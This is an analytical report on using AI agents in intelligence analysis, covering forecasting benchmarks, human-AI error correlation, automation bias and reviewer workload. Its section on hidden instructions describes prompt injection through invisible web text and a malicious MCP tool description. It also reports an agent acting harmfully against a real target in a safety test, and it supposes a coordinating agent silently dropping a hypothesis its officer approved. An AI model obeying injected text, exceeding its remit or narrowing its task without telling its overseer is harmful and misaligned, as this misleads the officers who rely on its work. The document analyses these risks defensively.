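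Snow Globe did not test how errors build up when agents pass work to one another. The wider research has not measured this well either. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it across a complete system for open-source intelligence. That study reported a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce.

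A model's performance on short questions is a poor guide to how well it does longer work. In one study that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72 per cent. In another study, models followed the routine of a cyber threat analyst, who sorts incoming material, investigates it and writes a report. None of the models met analysts' standards for report quality or for describing complex attackers.

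Today's agents would probably do better than the older models in those studies, but a model can know the right answers and still search badly or combine the evidence wrongly. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agents only when nobody was trying to mislead them. An intelligence agency cannot expect those conditions, so its tests should also include people trying to deceive the agents.

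### Instructions hidden in collected documents

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it is working on as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as a command. An attacker can therefore try to manipulate an agent by placing instructions in material it will read. This is called prompt injection.

Suppose the brigade's security office posts an item on a website for railway enthusiasts. The item includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to describe all rail traffic in the district as part of the spring exercise. A person looking at the page wouldn't see the instruction, but the web agent might follow it. If the web agent also copied the instruction into its summary, the hypothesis agent would receive it from another member of the team and might follow it too.

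The NSA described how hidden instructions can spread from agent to agent in this way. It recommended treating the output of every tool and model as untrusted and inspecting it before the next tool or model uses it. It did not give figures for how often such attacks succeed or how many of them inspection would stop.

The danger would remain even if agents were kept off the internet, because agencies want them to read intercepted emails and captured files, which also contain text that adversaries wrote. Even a tool's description can contain instructions. In one case the NSA cited, researchers connected a malicious MCP server to a system that also had access to WhatsApp. The server's tool description was harmless at installation but changed after the second use, and the system exposed the user's messages.

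Filters can catch some hidden instructions, but an attacker can keep rewording them. The agency can also limit what a successful attack achieves. It could stop the web agent from opening secret files or sending messages. It could also have the agent fill in a form with the date, place, number of wagons and link instead of writing a free-form summary. Software would reject any entry that did not fit the form, so most commands could not reach the other agents. A false number of wagons could still get through, and the team would need another source to check it.

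Agents that read secret material should not also search the public web. If an agent knew about the cancelled leave and typed the brigade's number into a public search engine, the query could reveal what the agency was interested in. The NSA gave a similar example from GitHub, a software site, where tools with access to both private and public collections of code allowed attackers to copy private material into public ones. The NSA recommended separate groups of tools for public and sensitive data.

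### Deciding what agents may do alone

Agents can also act outside their remit when nobody has attacked them. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent under test had acted harmfully against a real target, and that telling it the target was a real person did not make it less likely to do so, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI had turned off some safeguards for the test and found no resulting harm, according to its *Incident Report*, but the agent's behaviour is a reason not to rely on instructions alone when granting autonomy.

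An agency can tell the brigade team not to contact anyone outside the building, but it should also withhold any tool that could send a message. It can add tools one at a time later if the team behaves well without them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommended increasing agents' independence gradually and reducing it again after failures.

The DIA's plans distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions. Kinney said that some missions could have a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. For irreversible actions such as firing weapons, he wanted a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it takes effect, according to DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026).

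In the brigade's case, a search of stored reports is easy to repeat, so the team could run one without asking. A new satellite pass uses time that another target may need. A question to an allied service would reveal what Washington suspects. A key judgment may influence a president before anyone can correct it. These last three steps should require the officer's approval, even though none involves a weapon.

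Even if she approves the plan at the start, she may not know what the agents are doing an hour later. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argued that people and agents have to maintain their agreement as the agents revise their plans, and warned that a person can understand the task the same way an agent does and still lose effective oversight. Their argument is theoretical but plausible.

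Suppose the officer approves a plan to test two explanations, a redeployment and the spring exercise. After finding the wagon booking, the coordinating agent cancels the remaining searches on the exercise to save time. It has used only permitted tools, but the officer still believes the team is testing both explanations. The system should therefore pause for her approval before the agent drops an explanation or changes the question, as well as at the points she chose in advance.

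The NGA is developing agents for individual tasks and wants to share them across the intelligence community. According to GovCIO's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve*, the NGA's AI chief, Michelle Aten, said the agency needed to monitor the agents continuously so it could withdraw any that behaved abnormally. Sharing an effective agent would save other agencies from building their own. But if the shared search agent missed the exercise report, teams in several agencies could miss it too, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Withdrawing the agent would not correct the assessments it had already influenced.

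Kinney expects the DIA to work on connecting agents to one another over the next two to five years. He imagines a collection-management agent exchanging information with operations, logistics and planning agents in a military command. If the brigade team belonged to such a network, its unfinished judgement could reach a planning agent before the officer had read the draft. She would need to control what the team sends to other agents as well as to people.

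## Dividing judgement between analyst and machine

Somebody has to decide what the evidence on the missile brigade means, whether one assistant or a team of agents prepares the draft. The CIA's Michael Ellis has promised that AI "won't do the thinking", according to Defense One. An analyst's thinking includes choosing which explanations to test, weighing the reports, estimating a likelihood and deciding how much confidence to place in it. Software can already do some version of each. His promise therefore makes more sense as a rule the CIA means to follow than as a description of what the technology can't do.

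### Who frames the question

One objection from inside the intelligence community is that a model that drafts an assessment also does part of the analysis. Suppose an analyst is trying to explain why a brigade's launchers are moving, and the assistant's first draft considers two explanations, a redeployment and the spring exercise. She may argue with the draft for an hour and reverse its conclusion without ever considering a third explanation, that the launchers are going by rail to a depot for repairs. On this view, the analyst's job has changed from interpreting the evidence to judging an interpretation she didn't write.

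Human colleagues frame problems for each other too, but an analyst may go back to the model every time she wants a paragraph rewritten, and each reply can steer her again. Everyone in the building may also use the same model. Ten copies of it would tend to offer the most common explanation, whereas ten colleagues would probably come up with several.

People who make this objection sometimes add that models only rearrange patterns and cannot produce new knowledge. That claim has become harder to defend. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster describes doubting for a similar reason that language models were the right tool for forecasting, then dropping the doubt once they were solving important open problems in mathematics. The objection about framing doesn't depend on the claim, because a tool can narrow an analyst's choices without producing new knowledge,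 as a paper form with only two boxes would.

A model's framing can also help. The model might suggest the repair depot to an analyst who had thought only of war and exercises. Whether an agency gains or loses depends on how accurate the model's judgements are and whether the model and the analyst tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured both on public questions.

### Analysis as delegation

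Another way to divide the work starts from what intelligence is for. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret what they cannot. A military planner, for example, can't watch an enemy's missiles in person and has no time to work through all the reporting on them. On this view, policymakers have always relied on reasoning they couldn't fully check, and an analyst who passes part of the work to a machine is extending a delegation that already exists.

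*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as splitting up a task. An analyst can give a model the authority to count fuel trucks in an image, but if the count is wrong, her name is still on the assessment. She can check the count in a minute, but if she delegates the question of what a general intends, she may have to wait months to learn whether the model was right, and sometimes she never will.

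One advantage of delegating judgement to a machine is that developers can retest it on past events. They can wipe a forecasting system's memory, give it only the information available before a past event, and run it again with different instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An agency can't do this with an analyst who remembers how the crisis ended. The method works only if the underlying model did not learn the outcome in training, so the agency needs events more recent than the training data.

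William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, argues for a broader change in *Software-Defined Intelligence*. He proposes six forms of software-defined intelligence, with investments and policy changes to support them, and warns that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices. Engineers call equipment such as radios "software-defined" when they can change its functions by rewriting code. An office that applied the idea to analysis might write its method of judging missile movements as code, test the code on old cases, and revise it when it failed.

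He had given a similar warning in *Agile Analysis* (2023), which proposed a seven-step process that would put all-source analysts and collection experts in teams with data engineers and software developers. The competition he worried about has since become cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from leading human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A policymaker with a simple question about a foreign election may not wait for the CIA. She still needs an agency for questions about the brigade, because no start-up has the intercept or the informant.

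In their joint study, SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also argued for wider use of AI in all-source analysis. They suggested that the United States and Australia agree on analytic standards for AI, exchange test results, share what they learn about managing mixed teams, and try AI on specific problems in a shared, highly classified data cloud. Exchanging test results would probably be the most useful of these steps, because agencies have published little about how accurate their tools are.

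The think tank RAND took a more cautious line in work for the US Air Force. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) recommended starting with tools that fit existing routines, and choosing them selectively because analysts tire of new software. They also argued that analysts who understand the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its errors. An analyst who knows that a detection model was trained on images of road convoys would be wary of it when the brigade travels by rail. Errors are harder to anticipate with a commercial language model, whose developer may not disclose its training data. Warren and colleagues also focused mainly on finding and tracking targets, where errors often become apparent sooner than in judgements about a general's plans.

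The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* reported that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. If that is right, some offices have already let software make judgements, and the public has no evidence of how good those judgements were.

### Machine forecasts against skilled people

Forecasting contests give the best public evidence on the quality of machine judgement, because all entrants answer the same questions and are scored against what actually happens. In October 2025, language models still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, on ForecastBench. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs separate contests between teams of AI systems and professional forecasters it selects.

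| 2026 | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Around March | ForecastBench, questions from prediction platforms | Superforecasters 80.3, best AI system 75.8 (100 is perfect, 50 equals always answering 50%) |
| Spring | Metaculus, professionals against the best bots | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points a question |
| July | ForecastBench, all questions | Several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters |
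| Summer | Metaculus, ten professionals against the ten best bots | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points a question |
| September | Metaculus Cup, open to people and bots | AI systems first, second and fifth |

The March scores come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecast on those same platform questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The change on Metaculus was just as quick. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals led the bots by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, but that their lead this summer was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But Metaculus's February projection that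 AI would not overtake its professionals until the middle of 2027 now looks slow (Metaculus, 2026).

Such a system can be built with little time and money. Jeffrey Liang spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, beating the bots of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Much of the machines' strength comes from the amount they read. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks people still have better judgement, but often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

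Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* pointed out that ForecastBench compares today's systems with forecasts people made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although research has found that superforecasters do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that the old baseline is a weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for this autumn. The Metaculus results don't have that problem, since people and bots answered the same questions in the same season, and they point the same way.

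A more serious difficulty for intelligence agencies is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its platform questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price they received. The superforecasters hadn't either, though they and Cassi's system came closest. A system can therefore score well by staying near the market price. Agencies have no market price for questions such as whether a brigade will move, and if such a market existed, its traders would not have seen the intercepted communications that analysts have.

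The contests also cover far more than geopolitics. Questions in the Metaculus Cup included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus, and all were answered within about four months. Policymakers often ask conditional questions instead, such as whether the brigade would still move if the ally reinforced its border. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier. It also reported that specialists believed the systems had since improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

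On public questions that resolve within months, the best machine forecasts are about as good as those of the best people. Most analysts are not superforecasters, so an agency can't assume that its own staff would forecast better than a machine. It also can't assume that a system would do as well with a handful of ambiguous secret reports as it does with the internet. It could test both assumptions by having analysts and a model answer the same classified questions separately for a year.

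### When two judgements beat one

If neither the analyst nor the model is clearly better, combining their judgements is an obvious thing to try. Suppose each estimates how many launchers the brigade will move. Neither tends to guess high or low, and their errors have the same variance, which is the average squared error. If they split the difference, the error variance of the average is

(1 + r) / 2

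of what either had alone, where r is the correlation between their errors. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors. Squaring it leaves half the original variance, plus another half multiplied by r for the mistakes they share.

If r is 0.2, averaging leaves 60 per cent of the error variance. If r is 0.9, it leaves 95 per cent, so the second opinion is hardly worth having.

The formula assumes that the analyst and the model are equally accurate. If they are not, a simple average can do harm. With a correlation of 0.2, the average is worse than the model alone once the analyst's typical error is about 55 per cent larger than the model's, and with a correlation of 0.9, just over 5 per cent larger is enough. An agency with a long record of how accurate both have been could give more weight to the more accurate one, but for most subjects it has no such record yet.

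Results from practice are mixed, as this arithmetic would suggest. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Models have improved a great deal since those experiments, so it is harder for a person to improve on a model's estimate by simply averaging in their own. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament to predict how new ventures would fare, in which averaging the predictions of the best human expert and the best model did worse than using the model's alone. No other pairing of a person and a model helped either.

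How closely human and machine errors match depends on the task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that they were positively correlated on ForecastBench, which limits the benefit of combining human and machine judgements. But *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people's decisions resemble each other's more than they resemble a machine's. If so, an agency that can get only two opinions may do better with an analyst and a model than with two analysts who trained together. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats their errors.

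Berger and colleagues tested a simple way to use this. A person and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If each of the three is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the method is right about 90 per cent of the time. That matches a majority vote of three people, but the method needs a second person in only about a third of cases. On six existing sets of decisions, two of them geopolitical forecasts, the method beat a three-person vote by up to 10 percentage points and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions.

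It works better for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a launcher, than for full assessments. It also stops when the analyst and the machine agree, so if both miss the repair depot, nobody else reviews the case.

People are most likely to add something when they know things the machine doesn't. The officer who handles the informant has watched him answer questions for years and may notice that his story about cancelled leave sounds rehearsed. Little of what the officer notices gets into a report. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, gives another reason to keep people's judgement separate. Writing about how spies plan routes to avoid surveillance, he says that if both sides use the same AI tools, each can predict the other, and "independent, idiosyncratic, human judgment" can break the stalemate. The brigade's commander could likewise ask a commercial model which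 signs would suggest a harmless exercise and then arrange for them to appear, but an analyst who knew his habits might not be fooled.

### Reading the machine's draft first

All of these gains depend on the analyst having her own view to combine with the machine's. If she reads the machine's draft first, she may anchor on its conclusion and move too little from it.

Suppose an analyst and a model are equally accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.2 if they worked separately. An even average of their estimates would leave 60 per cent of the error variance that either would have alone. But if the analyst reads the model's draft first and gives it nine-tenths of the weight in her final estimate, about 86 per cent remains. She still improves on her unaided judgement, but she loses nearly two-thirds of the gain from an even average.

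The loss can change the wording of a key judgment. Suppose the model's estimate of the probability of a move is 85 per cent and the analyst's own would have been 50. Weighting the two equally gives about 68 per cent, or "likely" on ODNI's scale. If she gives the draft nine-tenths of the weight, the result is about 82 per cent, or "very likely". A reviewer may then take the agreement between analyst and machine as confirmation, although the correlation between their final errors in this example is 0.99.

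The nine-tenths figure is invented, and the true weight probably varies with the analyst, the subject and the deadline. Berger and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted bad AI advice and others in which they rejected good advice, so some analysts may move too little for a different reason. A draft also includes only some reports and explanations, so even an analyst who ignores its estimate may repeat the model's mistakes. The arithmetic above omits this effect, which would make the loss larger.

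*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes evidence on the other side. In a preregistered study, whose plan was fixed in advance, AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the assistant was instructed to be overconfident. Advice from a good model can evidently help people who read it before settling on an answer. The study did not establish why the advice helped, or that people did better than they would have by writing down their own forecast before reading it.

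The problem grows when several agencies consult the same system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source. Suppose five agencies give separate estimates about the brigade, and the correlation between any two agencies' errors is 0.2. Averaging the five estimates leaves 36 per cent of the error variance. If all five agencies start from the same model's draft and the correlation rises to 0.8, averaging leaves 84 per cent. Most of the benefit of having five agencies would then be lost, even though all five still took part in coordination.

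### Writing down a judgement beforehand

The simplest remedy is for the analyst to record her view before she opens the draft. In studies that Berger and colleagues cite, people likewise made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. For the brigade, the analyst might write down a likelihood, the explanations she is considering and the evidence that would change her mind. The system would then lock the note and show her the draft. If she moved from 50 to 80 per cent, she would have to say which report or argument had persuaded her.

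This takes time, because she has to read enough of the reporting to have a view worth recording. A number typed in ten seconds to get past a prompt would add noise to the average. She also won't be fully independent if a machine chose which reports reached her desk. An office could reduce that problem by letting her run her own search first, or by starting her and the model on different parts of the evidence. In research on the second option, described in the forecasting survey, giving forecasters separate evidence avoided herding and led to more substantial revisions. The analyst and the model would each start with less of the evidence, so they would need to share it before settling on a final estimate.

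A written record of her first estimate could also make an analyst stubborn. If her managers can see that she began at 50 per cent, she may defend the figure to avoid looking careless, or learn to write "roughly even chance" every time. Agencies could discourage this by scoring first estimates over many questions and keeping them out of individual appraisals, at least at the start.

The strongest reason to keep analysts' first estimates is that without them an agency cannot learn whether its analysts or the model are better at a given task. If analysts only edit drafts, the archive will contain just the model's estimate and an edited version of it. With separate estimates, the agency might find that the model is better at forecasting elections and its analysts are better at judging a particular general, and it could weight their estimates accordingly.

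The agency could test the procedure by randomly choosing half of the questions for analysts to record a judgement on before reading the draft, and having them read the draft first on the other half. It would then score both sets against what happened, and should also score the model alone. If the model alone were much more accurate, the agency should conclude that the analysts' changes were making the estimates worse on those questions.

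Until agencies have such results, recording a judgement makes most sense for key judgements and for subjects where the analyst has information the model lacks, and little sense for counting trucks.

### Who could propose, decide and veto

One reason to leave some decisions with people, even where a model forecasts as well as they do, is that whoever makes a judgement has to answer for it. Another is that software can safely make a decision only if somebody can check the result easily or reverse it. The table below applies both considerations to the brigade. Software may block a draft for a mechanical fault, such as a report number that doesn't exist, but not because its estimate differs from the analyst's. Otherwise a false objection could hold up a true warning. A large disagreement should bring in a second analyst instead.

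| Task | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing explanations to test | Analyst first, then the model adds to her list | Analyst | Reviewer, by requiring another explanation |
| Sorting incoming reports | Model | Model, at a threshold set by the office | Analyst, by reopening rejected material |
| Counting trucks or extracting dates | Model | Model for routine facts, analyst for any that support a key judgment | Analyst, after checking the source |
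| Estimating the likelihood of a move | Analyst and model, separately | Analyst, with a second analyst if the two estimates are far apart | Reviewer, if she has not explained a large revision |
| Setting the confidence level | Analyst, after the model lists gaps in the sources | Analyst | Reviewer |
| Drafting the text | Model | Analyst | Software, for broken citations; reviewer, for anything else |
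| Requesting a new satellite pass | Analyst or model | Analyst | Collection manager |
| Sending the assessment to policymakers | Analyst | Agency manager | Head of the agency |

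## Whether analysts catch machine errors and keep the skill to do so

An analyst with the authority to reject a machine's draft still has to notice its errors. Agencies rely on analysts to do this whenever they promise that people will review what AI produces.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose an assistant's draft on the missile brigade cites an imagery report for this sentence: "The garrison has refilled its fuel depot twice this month, which suggests preparation for a long move."

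The reviewer has to notice that the sentence needs checking, even though it reads well and fits the rest of the draft. She then has to reopen the report, where she learns that a satellite photographed tankers at the depot gate on two days but nobody saw them unload. She also has to judge the inference, because the army would also need a full depot for its spring exercise. She needs time to do this before the deadline and enough standing to cut the sentence if her manager likes it.

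The error gets through if she fails at any of these points. Suppose she has a 70 per cent chance of noticing the sentence, 80 per cent of then opening the report, 90 per cent of spotting the mistake and 90 per cent of getting the sentence removed. She would stop the error only about 45 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why training analysts to read sources closely achieves little if the analysts seldom open them.

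People often use unreliable cues to decide what to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Endnotes could therefore make a bad draft more convincing to a reviewer who doesn't check them. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents took similar shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

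The kind of supervision also affects how an analyst can fail. An analyst who approves each output fails by accepting a wrong one. An analyst who supervises a stream of outputs and steps in when necessary can also fail by doing nothing, because no alert told her to act. Psychologists call these errors of commission and omission, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias covers both. An agency can measure errors of commission by counting the wrong outputs its reviewers approved, but, as with triage misses, it can find errors of omission only by checking the unreviewed outputs.

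Some outputs are also much harder to check than others. Ellison separates work that analysts could have done themselves with enough time from results they could never have produced unaided. If a model flags a faint pattern in five years of rail traffic, a reviewer can't redo the calculation by hand and has to rely on other evidence, such as the model's track record on earlier troop movements.

### Experiments with wrong advice

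Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

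People with the least background in AI switched their answer after the algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. A moderate background seems to have made people more trusting of the algorithm. Some of its advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

In May 2025 the experiment was repeated with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who are closer to the job than the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, the cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it, against 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also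 switched their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but they did not test that. The two surveys were also three years apart.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which looks like a much bigger problem than automation bias. The figure probably overstates distrust, because it counts everyone who kept their answer as having rejected the advice.

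The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice. That gives almost exactly the 516 trials in the analysis, so the count seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding their combat system's correct identification.

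Wrong suggestions from a machine can mislead experienced professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Part of each gap arises because right suggestions helped, so wrong ones probably reduced accuracy by less than the full gap.

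*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was with no advice. It also reports that people defer more as advice gets harder to check.

Recent experiments have found the same tendency in other work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people a model's two leading answers to each of 122 questions on which it had low confidence. People adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. They could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but not well, and an agency would most want a person's judgement when the model has low confidence.

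*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared expert tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the crowd workers 75.5 per cent. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on those questions. When the AI supplied written reasoning alone, the tutors no longer had a significant advantage over the crowd workers, which should concern agencies whose AI assistants produce written reasoning.

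Other results are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond. Reviewers caught most of the AI assistant's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its wrong ones hurt them. They had a list of requirements to check, so their task was more like checking a draft's citations than judging whether a brigade will move.

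In a trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests the doctors were not copying its assessments. But the doctors saw the patients themselves, whereas an analyst who reads only a machine's summary has no independent view of the evidence.

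Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on what the software shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for fact-checkers. One that included search results and a list of evidence raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent when the AI's verdict was right, and did not measurably reduce it when the verdict was wrong. An agency could try showing reviewers the passages behind a claim before showing them the machine's conclusion.

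Better models may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Even so, fewer errors may get through overall. If a model makes ten errors in 100 findings and reviewers catch 70 per cent, three get through. If a better model makes two and complacent reviewers catch only 30 per cent, one or two get through, though they may be the subtlest.

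### A safeguard that researchers seldom test

In their July 2026 survey of AI for open-source intelligence, Palmieri and colleagues divided the field into nine areas of use. Researchers had proposed human oversight in five of them but had not fully validated it in any. No paper on agents had tested whether oversight worked. Palmieri and colleagues still recommend leaving verification to analysts as the most defensible arrangement for now. That is a reasonable default, but almost nobody has measured how well analysts do this checking.

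The survey's argument that reviewers may be unreliable relies heavily on a study of ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters with an average of 15 years' experience. Each read 56 short texts about cyber threats. Half were genuine, and the other half came from GPT-2, a small early language model further trained on cybersecurity writing. The reviewers accepted 79 per cent of the fakes as true and only 74 per cent of the genuine texts, so they could not tell the two apart.

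However, the rules barred the experts from using search engines or other outside sources, so the study tested whether they could notice a fake by reading it, not whether they would have caught it after opening the source. Palmieri and colleagues call the evidence strong, although elsewhere they criticise the field for relying on samples this small.

*What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* (Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec, 2025) reports a similar test with another small model, in which cybersecurity professionals again did no better than chance, at about 50 per cent. A purpose-built detector correctly identified 98.5 per cent of the test texts and 88.5 per cent of texts from unfamiliar data. Such a detector could help screen for planted reports, but it would be little use on an assistant's draft, because the reviewer already knows a machine wrote it and needs to know whether it is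 true.

### One analyst and twenty agents

Suppose one analyst supervises 20 agents that each produce one finding an hour. In an eight-hour shift they produce 160 findings, of which eight are wrong if the error rate is 5 per cent. A proper check takes ten minutes, so even without a break she can check only 48 findings, or 30 per cent.

If she picks the 48 at random, her sample will contain 2.4 of the eight errors on average. If she catches 80 per cent of those, she will stop about two errors and about six will go through. If she also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct findings she checks, she will throw out about two of them.

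The analyst could skim all 160 findings at three minutes each. To stop as many errors as she does with careful checks, she would have to catch 24 per cent of them while skimming. She might catch that share of broken citations, but probably not of flawed inferences.

The table compares other ways to organise the checking, assuming that each check catches 80 per cent of errors and that two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

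| Arrangement | Analysts needed | Errors stopped, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 48 | 1 | 1.9 |
| The 48 riskiest findings, if they contain 5 of the errors | 1 | 4.0 |
| Two analysts check the same random 48 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Two analysts check different findings, 96 in all | 2 | 3.8 |
| Every finding checked once | 3.3 | 6.4 |

Risk-based sampling makes the best use of one analyst's time, provided the office can tell which findings are risky. The office might choose findings that rest on a single source, contradict earlier reporting or support a key judgment. Errors in findings that support a key judgment do more damage, even if they are no more common. A few checks should still go to a random sample of the other findings, as in triage.

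A second reviewer stops more errors by checking different findings than by repeating the first reviewer's checks. Repeating checks makes sense for the few claims an assessment depends on, where it would cut the chance of missing an error from one in five to one in 25. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's verdict, because a colleague's approval can discourage checking just as a confident draft can.

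All these estimates depend on the 80 per cent catch rate, which an office can measure by planting errors. Suppose it adds two known errors to the analyst's checks each shift, and after 50 shifts she has caught 55 of the 100. Her true rate is then probably between 45 and 65 per cent, and she would stop only 1.3 of the eight real errors by checking a random sample. Planted errors take up two of her 48 checks, but they also give her more practice at finding mistakes. The office must list them separately and remove every one before it releases a product.

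*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers a method for creating test errors, although it tested AI reviewers of scientific papers. The researchers changed numbers to contradict the results, reversed conclusions, and rewrote descriptions of figures so that they no longer matched the figures. They also checked that a reviewer could detect each error. An intelligence office could change a truck count or turn "has not left" into "has left". It should also delete a plausible alternative explanation from some drafts.

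Software can also prompt reviewers to think before they accept a plan, but the wording of the prompt can affect how many errors they catch. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people prompted about a plan's assumptions missed the fewest of the AI's errors. Those given "what if" prompts missed the most, even more than people given no prompt. An agency should test such prompts on its own analysts before requiring them.

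The office could instead run fewer agents. One analyst can check all the work of six agents if she does nothing else. Or the office could make checks faster. If each check took three minutes, with no loss of quality, she could check all 160 findings and stop more than six of the eight errors.

### How the next generation learns

A reviewer notices something odd at a garrison's fuel depot because she knows what a normal spring there looks like. Analysts have usually learned this through routine work, such as reading intercepts, building chronologies and drafting short items for senior colleagues to correct. Agencies now want to give much of that work to machines. This would save time immediately, but in ten years few people might be able to supervise the agents competently.

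Evidence on trainees is limited. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that warnings that trainees accept a model's answers too soon come largely from viewpoint papers and surveys. Structured help from a model can improve trainees' immediate diagnoses, but that doesn't show how well they will later diagnose without it.

Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group in a later exam without it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm. An assistant for junior analysts could likewise prompt them to explain the evidence themselves before it offers an explanation.

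Experienced people can lose skills too. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

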